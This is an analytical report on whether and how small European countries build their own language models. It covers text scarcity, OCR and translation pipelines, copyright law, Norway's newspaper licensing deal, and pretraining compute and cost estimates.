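Estonia's minister of justice and digital affairs, Liisa Pakosta, said that the survival of Estonian depends on deals like the one with Meta and on giving data away. One of the Serbian researchers predicted that languages without digital infrastructure will "slowly fade away", as unwritten languages did. The Institute of the Estonian Language collects text partly to make sure Estonian "thrives in the digital age", according to Aedmaa and Uiboaed (2025) in *Advancing Language Resources*.

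The argument behind these statements is that if AI tools work better in English, people who can use English will do more of their work in it. They will then write less in their own language, later models will have less recent text in that language to learn from, and the gap in quality will grow. A difference in price could have the same effect, since the same page takes more tokens in a small language.

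The evidence for the first step is thin. Pakosta and the Serbian researcher offered predictions, not measurements of speakers changing language. To test it, researchers would need to track which language people use with AI tools over several years, and whether those who switched to English return when the tools improve. They would also have to separate the effect of AI from older pressures, since English was already common in science, software and entertainment. The first step also becomes less plausible as the strongest commercial models become nearly as good in other languages as they are in English.

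If the danger is real, a national model will do little to reduce it unless many people use it. People need to find their language in the tools they already have, which mostly come from large foreign companies. Tilde worked on a similar problem when it started about 30 years ago. Most software in Latvia was then either outdated Russian software or foreign software that did not support local languages, so Tilde supplied keyboard layouts and fonts that let people write Latvian on foreign systems. The equivalent today would be to give every developer good text and good tests in the local language.

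### Keeping people who can build models

The United Kingdom trained the people behind the AI company DeepMind, but Google bought the company in 2014 for about $500 million. Chatham House links the sale to a steady movement of British researchers out of universities and to the United States. Its argument is about middle powers, which are much larger than Slovenia or Estonia. A small country has fewer specialists, so losing one research group could end its work on language models.

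How a country can keep such people depends on the skills it needs. Adapting a foreign model teaches a team to clean text, run training on a supercomputer and test the result. People learn to design a model and choose its whole training mix only by pretraining one, at home or in a joint project such as OpenEuroLLM. Even a country that buys all its models needs some expertise, because somebody has to check whether a commercial model writes good Estonian, for example.

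This reason can justify almost any project, since every project employs someone. Chatham House itself warns that too much emphasis on research may be a short-term trap if it takes away from putting AI to use. A government could reasonably ask how many people a project will train and what they will work on after the funding ends.

### "Everyone works in English"

In 2021 and 2022 a Serbian research team applied for public money to build language models and other tools, and failed both times. The team leader told Antonijević Ubois that international reviewers rated the application highly, while domestic reviewers objected that Serbian is a small language and that everyone works in English. The team got its money in 2023. Its leader says the whole country needs language technology, just as it needs electricity and the internet.

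The objection may be fair for scientists and programmers, but it is weaker for a pensioner with a question about benefits or a child doing homework, whom the state usually has to serve in its official language. Even a lawyer who speaks excellent English needs a model that can read Serbian to summarize a Serbian court judgment. These are reasons for some model to handle the language well, but they don't establish that the state should build it.

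### Prestige, and what the money buys

National pride plays a part. In *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (2026), Kayser-Bril of the research organization AlgorithmWatch compares language models with the national dictionaries that young states once compiled. He reports that the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty". In 2022, Spain, whose main language is widely spoken, allocated 1 billion euros over five years, which he says was partly intended to help it dominate AI services in Latin America. Bergmanis says that Tilde's project is "partly emotional" for its Baltic team.

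A national model can be both a source of pride and useful, as dictionaries were. Government spending is a better test of motive. If prestige were the main motive, we would expect governments to spend mostly on a model with a national name and little on the dull work of collecting text. Kayser-Bril gives spending figures for three small countries without naming his sources, and official documents show larger sums for all three.

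| Country | Kayser-Bril's figure | Official documents |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | About 30,000 euros a year | 313,000 to 320,000 euros a year, 2022–2026 |
| Estonia | Close to 1 million euros a year | Apparently 5 million euros in 2026, for a broader category |
| Lithuania | Almost 10 million euros | 26 million euros in total, for 16 projects |

The Slovak figure is too low by a factor of about ten. Two ministries each contribute 75,000 euros a year to the Slovak National Corpus for goods and services, and the Slovak Academy of Sciences pays the wages of ten staff, under the current contract, the Slovak Ministry of Education's *Zmluva o združení prostriedkov na tvorbu a rozvoj Slovenského národného korpusu*. Until 2016 the ministries gave 60,000 euros each, according to the Ministry of Education's earlier contract of the same name (2017). The money pays for collections of modern, historical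 and translated texts, a database of specialist terms and a conference. The current contract lists ten tasks, and none of them is to train a language model.

The two figures for Estonia probably cover different things. A budget chart from the Estonian Ministry of Finance (2025) shows a language programme of 10 million euros for 2026. Half appears to go to "language infrastructure and language technology", and the rest is for teaching and promoting the language. Infrastructure may well include dictionaries and archives that have little to do with AI. Kayser-Bril's figure is close to the roughly 1 million euros a year that Estonia planned for language technology projects alone between 2011 and 2017.

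The Lithuanian funding is one-time. Utka explains that it comes from the European Union's recovery fund, and that a state agency runs 11 of the 16 projects while research institutions run the other five. The Lithuanian Ministry of the Economy and Innovation expects the projects to produce 23 datasets. The figure of "almost 10 million" may come from the ministry's announcement of five calls worth over 9 million euros, the first of which offered 3.8 million for a library of recorded speech. It could also be a yearly average of the 26 million. According to Vytautas Magnus University, one contract worth 5.1 million euros ran from December 2024 to April 2026 and paid a university and three companies to assemble a large Lithuanian corpus and train models on it.

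At least in Slovakia and Lithuania, much of the money has gone to text and speech data, which other developers can also use if the licences allow it. This is some evidence against prestige as the main motive. Utka also defends such spending on the practical grounds that data ages more slowly than technology. But it is hard to keep specialists on a 16-month contract. Slovakia's contract keeps a team together for five years, but at about 16,000 euros per person a year in wages and contributions, and a technology company could easily pay more.

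### State control and surveillance

Kayser-Bril also warns that governments have often used language policy to control people. His example is the Soviet Union, which from the mid-1930s forced many of its peoples to write in Cyrillic. (He writes that the rule covered every language, but Georgian and Armenian kept their own alphabets.) A government that chooses the training text for a national model could similarly favour its own version of history. When a country pretrains its own model, whoever runs the project controls, in practice, what the model learns. Publishing the data gives journalists and historians a chance to notice what was left out, which is an argument for fully open models over ones that are only domestic.

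Surveillance is a more immediate concern, though Lithuania's government has named it as a benefit. In a statement from the Lithuanian Ministry of the Economy and Innovation announcing over 12 million euros for six projects, Aušrinė Armonaitė, the economy minister at the time, said that Lithuanian language resources "can facilitate surveillance, intelligence analysis and cyber security". Better resources would also help foreign intelligence services read Lithuanian. Kayser-Bril suggests, not entirely seriously, that the enthusiasts who filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with badly translated gibberish may have made Greenland safer by spoiling the training data.

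Kayser-Bril reports fears that a model fluent in Romani, built without government funding, could help the police eavesdrop on Roma. For most small national languages, refusing to build a model would no longer prevent such eavesdropping, because commercial models already read them well. Romani is different because it has no state and models have had little text to learn it from.

Romarising's *Comprehensive Conference Summary* (2025), a blogger's commentary on a Romani language conference in Berlin, explains where such fears come from. Under the Nazis, Robert Ritter's research unit recorded the language and family trees of Roma and Sinti, and the regime used the records to choose people for sterilization, deportation and murder. Some Roma still guard the language for that reason. The blogger worries that police, border guards and child protection services can now use Google Translate, which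 includes Romani, just as Roma families abroad can.

Other Roma see a greater danger in being left out. The European Roma Institute for Arts and Culture is collecting Romani text and building an open archive with Microsoft's support, and its *Bringing Romani into the Future of AI* describes the project as community-led. That partly answers the objection, since Roma would decide what goes into the archive, but anyone could download it, including the police. Restricting access would protect speakers better, but it would also keep out many of the developers the institute wants to build tools that work in Romani.

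## How much text does a small language have, and can more be made?

The public web yields fewer than 30 billion tokens of clean text in most small national languages, while developers of English models have trillions. Slovene researchers have more than doubled their token count by adding PDFs, theses and scanned newspapers. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, add text in related languages, or have a model translate and write more, but this helps a model less than the same amount of new text written by people in the language. Publishers and national libraries already hold many well-written books and newspapers in digital form, but developers need a legal right to train on them.

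### Counting the text

Bergmanis and colleagues counted the text in each of TildeOpen's 34 languages after removing duplicates, spam and bad machine translations. Most of it comes from public web collections. They trained the model on some of the text more than once to give more weight to languages with less text. The table gives some of the counts, in billions of tokens.

| Language | Distinct text | Average times shown | Total in training |
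|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 0.3 | 2.30 | 0.6 |
| Maltese | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.1 |
| Icelandic | 1.7 | 2.24 | 3.9 |
| Macedonian | 3.6 | 2.33 | 8.4 |
| Serbian | 7.2 | 2.17 | 15.6 |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 2.35 | 22.9 |
| Norwegian | 10.8 | 2.41 | 25.9 |
| Estonian | 15.4 | 1.70 | 26.1 |
| Slovene | 16.7 | 1.56 | 26.1 |
| Swedish | 26.1 | 1 | 26.1 |
| Polish (for comparison) | 99.1 | 1 | 99.1 |
| English (for comparison) | 397.4 | 1 | 397.4 |

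A Serbian mathematician whom Antonijević Ubois interviewed estimates that English models are trained on between 3 and 14 trillion words. That is only a fraction of the English text that exists.

If we assume two tokens per word, Icelandic's 1.7 billion tokens are about 850 million words, or 10,000 books of 85,000 words each. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that would suit a model of only 85 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of GaMS-1B. The token counts for Icelandic, Irish and Maltese also slightly overstate how much text these languages have compared with the others. These three are not among the 17 languages that Tilde's tokenizer treats equally, so the same content probably takes more tokens in Icelandic than in Latvian.

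The number of speakers explains little about how much text a language has. Estonian has twice as much text as Serbian, with about an eighth of the speakers. Some of this gap may come from sorting errors, because Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin are so similar that software often confuses them. Tilde counts 14.5 billion tokens for Bosnian, which has far fewer speakers than Serbian. The four languages together have about 45 billion.

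### Why two counts of Slovene differ

Vreš and colleagues count about 40 billion tokens of Slovene, more than twice Tilde's 16.7 billion. The main reason is that they looked in more places. These are the Slovene sources that they used to train GaMS3, leaving out translations:

| Source | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Two web collections | 18.1 |
| Scans from the national library | 12.8 |
| PDF files found on the web | 7.9 |
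| University theses | 5.0 |
| Text collections from earlier projects | 4.6 |
| News | 2.3 |
| Law | 1.7 |
| Medicine | 1.6 |

The web collections alone come close to Tilde's figure. All the sources total 54 billion tokens, or 41 billion without the library scans, so the 40 billion estimate probably excludes the scans.

The two teams also used different tokenizers. The Ljubljana team used Gemma 3's, which probably splits the same Slovene text into more tokens than Tilde's does. The 54 billion tokens probably include many duplicates, because both web collections come from the same Slovene websites, and collections from earlier projects probably contain some of the same theses and news. Tilde searched all its Slovene text for repeated passages and removed them.

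Linguists add to the confusion by using "token" for a whole word, number or punctuation mark. *Training of large language model Mistral on Slovak language data* (Bednár, Dobeš and Garabík, 2025) notes this in a footnote. Its main Slovak collection has 5.3 billion tokens in the linguists' sense, and a language model's tokenizer would split the same text into many more. The paper also lists 104.7 billion tokens for a merger of three Slovak web collections. That figure is hard to believe, because Tilde found only 21.9 billion tokens in Slovak even when counting the smaller pieces a tokenizer produces. It may be an error for 10.47 billion.

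### Why Serbian has so little

Between March and July 2025, Antonijević Ubois interviewed ten specialists in Serbian language technology for about an hour each: three mathematicians, two computational linguists, a librarian, a data scientist, a philosopher of language, a software engineer and a digital humanist. She found them through referrals from one another, and most people in this small field would gain from more public money for Serbian. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of the obstacles to the work than of how much a national model would help.

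"The problem with data is that it simply doesn't exist," one of the mathematicians told her. His example was Kišobran ("Umbrella"), the largest Serbian collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Only 7 to 9 billion of its about 23 billion words are Serbian, and the rest are in other South Slavic languages. The specialists also complained about quality, since most Serbian training text comes from the web, which is mostly entertainment, casual conversation and daily news.

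Antonijević Ubois traces the shortage of training text partly to the destruction of libraries, but this probably explains little of it. Under Ottoman rule, looters and fires emptied the monasteries that had produced most Serbian manuscripts. In 1941 German bombs destroyed the National Library of Serbia, with more than 500,000 volumes, including 1,424 medieval manuscripts. This was a terrible loss to Serbian culture, but even if each manuscript had 100,000 words, all of them together would add about 2 per cent to the Serbian text in Kišobran. They also lacked the modern Serbian that a model needs to write, for example, a letter from the tax office. Many of the printed books presumably survive in other copies.

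The later obstacles matter more. Serbian institutions began digitizing in the 1980s, but they often scanned pages as images and never converted them into text. They also didn't coordinate, so they duplicated some work and left other material unscanned. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, which makes converting the scans harder.

Copyright keeps much of the remaining text out of collections. When Antonijević Ubois asked a computational linguist why no larger collection of good Serbian text existed, she answered simply, "Copyright." Another specialist had "no sympathy for copyright" and considered any work a public good where language is concerned, though writers might disagree.

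Money and staff are also scarce. Reviewers turned down one team's grant application for language resources and models because "everyone works in English". Most Serbian software companies work for foreign markets, and the specialists said that few people want to do the dull work of preparing and labelling text. After the study ended, Serbia's government office for information technology announced that it would build a Serbian model with some of the people interviewed for the study.

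### Reading old pages again

Scanned pages are the easiest of these problems to fix, because software has become much better at reading them. The Slovene national library gave Vreš and colleagues a large archive of old newspapers, journals and books as PDF files. Some files came with text that an older program had extracted, but that text had so many errors and so little formatting that the team extracted the text again. The team also processed theses from three universities, along with two mathematics and physics journals.

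The work had three stages:

1. *Reading the page.* A model turns the picture of a page into text. The team used three, because none was best at everything. The fastest, Marker, struggled with difficult layouts. Llama 4 Maverick was the best at theses, including their equations and tables, but was the slowest. The much smaller Nanonets-OCR-s coped best with old newspapers, where columns and notices are scattered across the page, but it sometimes repeated itself endlessly.
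2. *Joining the pages.* Gemma 3 27B first discards blank pages, advertisements and pages with only pictures. It then compares the end of each page with the beginning of the next, removes headers and footers, and repairs divided words. If one page ends in *nasled-* and the next starts with *nji*, the result should be *naslednji* ("next").
3. *Cleaning.* Simple rules repair wrongly coded letters, such as *č*, *š* and *ž*. For text from Nanonets-OCR-s, they also delete paragraphs longer than 15,000 characters and all but the first copy of a paragraph that appears more than 100 times, since both are signs that the model got stuck.

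The library's archive supplied about a quarter of the Slovene tokens in the main stage of training, making it the second-largest Slovene source. The theses from 2019 to 2024 added 2.3 billion tokens. The two journals contained fewer than 100 million words, so the team translated English mathematics to make up the difference.

Nearly all of the scanned library text is out of copyright and therefore old, so a model can learn about Slovene history from it but not about the current tax code. Some of its vocabulary and spelling will also be out of date. The team trained on all its sources together, so its results do not show how much the scans contributed.

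The team published its code, so other countries can use it, though a Serbian project would first have to test it on Cyrillic. PDF files on the web take even less work to obtain, because somebody else has already collected them in a public dataset, FinePDFs, which also covers Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian.

### Borrowing and repeating

A team that has used all the text it can find in its own language can add text from related ones. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian PDFs make up about 22 per cent of the main training mix for GaMS3. Vreš and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding such languages improved a model's Slovene. Adding them also helps a model handle texts that mix the languages.

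Some languages have no obvious source to borrow text from. Maltese, for example, descends from Arabic but uses Latin letters and has many Italian words. Models can also mix related languages. Bednár and colleagues found that the original Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from France, put words from other languages into its Slovak. Further training on Slovak text stopped this.

Repeating scarce text, or upsampling, needs no new material. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text to bring every language up to the 26.1 billion tokens they had for Swedish, but repeated none more than about two and a half times. Estonian reached the target, but Icelandic reached only 3.9 billion tokens, and its share of all the training text rose from about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

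The classic study of how far repetition can go is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. They trained several hundred models on English text and compared repeated text with fresh text. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but further passes added less and less. They summarized this with a formula, which for a model of suitable size is approximately

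D = U · [1 + 15.4 · (1 − e^(−r/15.4))],

where U is the amount of distinct text, r is the number of passes after the first, and D is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. For Icelandic, with U = 1.7 billion, four passes give the model 6.8 billion tokens that are worth about 6.3 billion fresh ones. Sixteen passes give it 27 billion tokens worth only about 18 billion. However often the model sees the text, it can never be worth more than about 28 billion.

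By this measure, Tilde could have repeated its text more often. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge this and say they held some data back for later work, such as teaching the model to handle longer documents. But Muennighoff and colleagues repeated a whole English training set, so their formula may not hold for Icelandic, which is a tiny part of a mix of 34 languages.

The formula also doesn't measure everything a country wants from its text. Repeating a text adds no new facts, so a model won't learn the name of a village's mayor from four passes over a text that doesn't include it. Frequent repetition makes a model more likely to memorize passages word for word, which can cause legal trouble if the passages are under copyright.

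### Translated and generated text

Machine translation can produce almost unlimited amounts of text. Vreš and colleagues used their own translation model to translate the English Wikipedia into Slovene. The English and Slovene versions together came to 11.5 billion tokens, while the original Wikipedias in Slovene, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian together have only 0.7 billion.

A model trained on a translated encyclopedia learns the Slovene words for general knowledge but not much about Slovenia, because the translation covers the same subjects as the original, and English Wikipedia has far more about Ohio than about Maribor. The Ljubljana team also had a model rewrite authentic Slovene web pages, which should keep more of the local content. But the rewriting model may introduce mistakes or make the style more uniform.

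Small languages also have very few examples for instruction tuning, and translation can supply more. The Ljubljana team translated about 80,000 English conversations whose answers had come from Alibaba's model Qwen. To catch translations that were incomplete or contained invented material, the team discarded any that were less than 0.73 or more than 1.35 times the length of the original. Early on, the Slovene model's answers often gave its name as Qwen, so the team generated new answers for the 694 conversations that mentioned the name. Training on another model's answers can also pass on less obvious habits that a search for its name would not find.

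The best-documented problem with training on translated text is that it can make a model's language unnatural. On a website where Slovene speakers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, GaMS3 ranked slightly below two older models from the same group. Vreš and colleagues think the main reason is that its Slovene reads more like machine translation, and they name reliance on translated data as the main drawback of their approach. The ranking is weak evidence, since GaMS3 had only 95 votes at the time. But the team had no reason to exaggerate a fault in its own model, and the explanation is plausible because translated sentences tend to keep English word order and idioms.

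A bad translation can do worse damage. One of the Serbian specialists told Antonijević Ubois that the state-funded Institute for Artificial Intelligence had machine-translated material from OpenAI and trained a model on it. The model then produced words such as *аффекција*, which is the English "affection" in Cyrillic letters. This is one critic's account, and the institute might describe its work differently.

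Even developers working in large languages now generate some of their training text. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, made a synthetic dataset to fill gaps in their Portuguese collection. For a small language, the danger is that generated text becomes a large share of the model's training data. Much of the web already contains machine-generated text. Bergmanis and colleagues examined the 300 most frequent web domains for each language and blocked the sites they found full of poor machine translation. As websites publish more AI-written text, developers will find it harder to recognize, and older collections will become more valuable.

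### What copyright law allows

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text in digital form. Article 3 lets research organizations and institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and publishers cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anybody, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved this use. For material on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable.

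A university can therefore collect newspaper articles for research even if the newspaper objects, while a company such as Tilde has to leave them out. The law is less clear if the university publishes its model and companies build products on it, because a publisher could argue that the project was no longer scientific research. The exceptions also allow only copying, so a team that lawfully trains on a novel is still not allowed to publish it as part of its training data. This makes it difficult to train a fully open model on modern books.

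The courts have not settled whether a model can contain an illegal copy. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics, holding that lyrics a model has memorized are copies and that the text and data mining exceptions do not cover them. A company that offers its model as an online service can change the service if it loses such a case, but the maker of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

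The EU's AI Act also requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs under Article 4, and to publish a summary of the training content. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork but not from these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a team that adapts someone else's model normally takes on the duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. GaMS3 is far below that threshold, since its team trained on 140 billion tokens and Google trained the original on about 12 trillion.

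Opt-outs do more harm in a small language because a few publishers may produce most of its professional writing. If two large newspaper groups in a country of a million people opt out, companies may be unable to train on most of the recent journalism in the language.

Serbia is outside the EU, and according to Antonijević Ubois its law has no comparable exception. She recommends asking authors and publishers for permission, as Iceland and Wales have done. Both got permission to use texts for free, but for collections meant mainly for linguists and language tools. Authors may be less willing to give their texts to a model that could compete with them.

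Slovak court proceedings are exempt from copyright. They are also the largest collection of a single kind of text listed by Bednár and colleagues, with 12 billion tokens as linguists count them. That is more than six times the size of the state-funded Slovak National Corpus. The corpus covers much more varied language, but the list gives its licence as "unavailable".

### Norway's experiment and the deal that followed

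In 2023 the Norwegian government asked the National Library to find out whether copyrighted text makes Norwegian models better and, if so, how to pay for it. The project, Mímir, collected text that anyone could use, including Wikipedia, web pages, government reports, program code, and out-of-copyright books and newspapers. The researchers then obtained copyrighted books and newspapers with the help of the rights holders, and compared models trained with and without this material.

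Models trained with the books and newspapers tended to do better on Norwegian tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make the results slightly worse. The tests may not measure what fiction improves, because a model trained on many novels might write better dialogue without answering more questions correctly. The result still matters for a government deciding which texts to pay for first.

The government started with newspapers. On 19 December 2025 the library signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses texts on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million kroner a year (about 4 million euros), adjusted for inflation, to train models on newspaper text and release those models to the public. The newspapers must be more than one year old, according to Kopinor, and the deal excludes photographs,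 magazines and the specialist press.

The contract deals with several problems that other countries will also face:

- *Missing rights holders.* Norwegian law allows an approved organization to license works on behalf of people it does not represent, so the library need not track down every freelance journalist.
- *Withdrawal.* A publisher can remove its articles at any time, but only from future training. Models that the library has already released stay available.
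- *Too many withdrawals.* The library can renegotiate or leave if what remains is no longer representative of Norwegian newspapers.
- *Competition.* Nobody may use the text to train specialized models that deliver news services.

The library may not pass the text on to other developers without the rights holders' consent, although it can let Norwegian universities train research models on it. As a result, these models cannot be fully open. The National Library of Norway (2026) acknowledges that restrictions in their licence also keep them from counting as open source. Users may not deliberately recreate the training text, or use the models for services whose main purpose is to replace access to the newspapers. Companies can otherwise use them commercially.

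The first models trained on the newspapers came out in August 2026, according to *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) by Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers. In November the money for the newspapers was ready to be paid out, according to *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) by Mediebedriftene, the publishers' association.

Books were supposed to be next. Kopinor and the library have negotiated an agreement, but the 2027 budget that the government proposed in October has no money for it, according to Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026). This opinion piece, by the heads of Kopinor and two organizations of publishers and writers, argues that books offer long arguments and specialist knowledge that newspapers lack. The three organizations' members would receive the money, but Mímir's results give the argument some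 support, at least for non-fiction.

Poorer or smaller countries may find the price hard to match. Norway pays almost as much for newspapers alone as Estonia appears to have budgeted for all its language infrastructure and technology in 2026. A fee per inhabitant would be more affordable. At Norway's rate of about 8 Norwegian kroner per inhabitant, Iceland would pay around 3 million kroner a year.

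Paying for text also doesn't settle what foreign developers have already taken. The contract excludes any text used to train a base model before the library trained it further. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* reports that researchers have found books by 27 Norwegian authors in Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta and others used for training. The books include 21 of the 47 novels in Margit Sandemo's popular series *Sagaen om Isfolket*. Her publisher had not known about this and called it a clear breach of copyright.

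## What does pretraining from scratch cost?

Renting the processors for one pretraining run of a medium-sized European model costs a few million euros, and perhaps less than a million on the newest hardware. Most small countries could afford that, but the final run may be only a minor part of the computing, because teams also need processors for trial runs and for generating training text. A team training only on one small language would run out of text long before it ran out of money. Many European teams pay no rent because they win free time on public supercomputers.

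### Counting the operations

Developers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. For a language model, the total is approximately

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training.

The 6 is the number of operations needed per parameter for each token of training. To make its prediction, the model multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards from the error in the prediction. It uses another multiplication and addition to calculate how changing the parameter would have affected the error, and one more of each to pass the error back to the previous layer, which brings the total to six.

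The rule ignores the computation needed to compare the tokens in a text with one another, so its estimates can be slightly low. For the 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model Apertus, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 7 per cent higher.

A tokenizer suited to the language reduces D. For Portuguese, a larger language, Corrêa and colleagues estimate that training with their own tokenizer takes about 30 per cent less compute than training with the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

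TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters and read 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

A computer that did a trillion operations per second would need more than 11,000 years for this.

### From operations to GPU-hours

Teams budget in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. Bergmanis and colleagues used 768 AMD graphics cards in the LUMI supercomputer, for a total of about 1.5 million GPU-hours. Each processor therefore averaged

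3.6 × 10²³ / (1.5 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 67 trillion operations per second.

AMD rates the card at up to 383 trillion, so the run reached about 17 per cent of the maximum. (Each card holds two chips, so the share would be about 35 per cent if Tilde counted chips instead of cards.) All large runs fall well short of the maximum, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an Italian model, gives an average of 21 per cent. Corrêa and colleagues reached about 46 per cent in a test with 256 processors. These differences affect the budget, because doubling the speed halves the GPU-hours needed.

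### What the processors cost to rent

*EngGPT2* assumes a price of 2 euros per GPU-hour, so the model's 250,000 GPU-hours would cost 500,000 euros. At the same price, training TildeOpen would have cost 3 million euros.

A recent training run suggests a somewhat higher price per GPU-hour. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes training a small model on his own with eight rented Nvidia B200 processors. He paid 998 dollars for 43 hours, or about 2.90 dollars per GPU-hour. At that rate, TildeOpen's 1.5 million GPU-hours would cost about 4.4 million dollars.

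But a B200 does far more in an hour than LUMI's processors. Vergnes's model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 65 billion tokens, so by the rule each of his processors averaged about 1,200 trillion operations per second, 18 times the figure for TildeOpen. At that speed, training TildeOpen would cost about 240,000 dollars. A run that large would probably be slower per processor, because hundreds of processors in many servers lose more time waiting for one another than eight do. At a third of his speed, it would cost about 700,000 dollars.

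Repeating TildeOpen's run today would probably cost from $0.7 million on the newest processors to $4 million on older ones. Even the higher figure is close to what Norway pays for newspaper text every year.

### Prelude, EuroLLM and Apertus

OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B on 3 December 2026, according to KIberblick. OpenEuroLLM says the model has 9.095 billion parameters. It was trained on 10 trillion tokens, in about 1.2 million steps of 8.4 million tokens each, so its training took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is one and a half times TildeOpen's total, although Prelude has less than a third as many parameters.

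The rule may slightly overstate Prelude's total because it counts the 1.07 billion parameters in the table that turns tokens into numbers. The model looks up rows in this table but doesn't multiply by them. The table is this large because the tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens to cover many languages. The rule also leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which partly offsets the overstatement.

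The table compares four European models. The last column assumes 2 euros per GPU-hour for all of them, although newer processors usually cost more to rent.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP | GPU-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 67 | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 million | €3 million |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 177 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 0.5–0.7 million (estimate) | €1–1.4 million |
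| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 1,100 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.1–2.4 million (estimate) | €2–5 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6–9 million | €12–18 million |

The estimate for Prelude assumes that OpenEuroLLM's 1,024 processors on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo ran at a speed between those in *EngGPT2* and in Corrêa and colleagues' test, since all three teams used Nvidia's A100 or a close variant. At such speeds, the run would have lasted six to fourteen weeks. *EuroLLM-22B* used 400 of the newer H100 processors on MareNostrum5 in Barcelona. The estimate for that model assumes that they ran about as fast as the similar processors used for Apertus.

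The range for Apertus instead reflects whether overheads are counted. Its team counted about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, excluding failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model. It estimates that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs with overheads included, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours.

GPU-hours are a poor unit for comparing projects. EuroLLM-22B needed about 50 per cent more operations than TildeOpen but probably used less than half the GPU-hours, because its processors were faster.

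Electricity is a small part of the cost. *Apertus* estimates that the processors used 5 gigawatt-hours during pretraining. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost 750,000 euros, compared with at least 12 million for renting the processors.

### Why Slovene alone cannot fill a large model

The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from researchers at DeepMind, Hoffmann and colleagues, who looked in 2022 for the model size that gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of training compute. If D = 20N, the formula for compute becomes

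C ≈ 6 · N · 20N = 120 · N².

With Prelude's compute, this gives a model of about 67 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. OpenEuroLLM instead trained a model about a seventh the size on over seven times as much text.

Such a choice makes sense if many people will use the model, because the rule of thumb leaves out the cost of running it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 9-billion-parameter model needs about a seventh as much computing for each answer as a 67-billion-parameter one. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up 18 gigabytes instead of 134 and fits on a single graphics card. The developer pays only once for the extra training that improves it.

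Developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 was trained on 11.5 trillion tokens, or nearly 4,000 per parameter. The Qwen 3 models were trained on about 36 trillion, or 9,000 per parameter for the 4-billion-parameter version.

The roughly 40 billion tokens of available Slovene text look small beside these figures. The largest model they suit depends on the ratio:

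- at 20 tokens per parameter, 2 billion parameters;
- at TildeOpen's ratio of 67, 600 million;
- at Prelude's ratio of 1,100, about 36 million.

By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four passes over the Slovene text are equivalent to about 150 billion tokens of new text, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model at the old ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. But Prelude, which is only slightly larger, was trained on nearly 70 times that many tokens.

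Training a model of 2 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost about 4,000 euros at *EngGPT2*'s cost per operation and only a few hundred dollars at Vergnes's. A Slovene university could easily afford that, so money is not the obstacle, but the model would probably fail any demanding test.

Corrêa and colleagues' work on Portuguese shows why. They tested saved versions of SmolLM3 from different points in its training to see when each test begins to show progress. Easy tests, such as choosing a sensible ending for a passage, gave a reliable signal before 200 billion tokens. On the harder ones, including Brazilian university entrance and bar exams, reading comprehension and the MMLU questions, the model did little better than guessing until it had trained on more than 660 billion tokens, and in some cases over a trillion.

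The team saw the same pattern in a model with about 0.6 billion parameters that it trained from scratch on 408 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, this model scored 40 on the easy tests and 1 on the hard ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of about the same size scored 26 on the easy tests and 32 on the hard ones. The team's model was better at Portuguese because it was trained mostly on Portuguese, while Qwen had more of the knowledge that exams require because it was trained for much longer.

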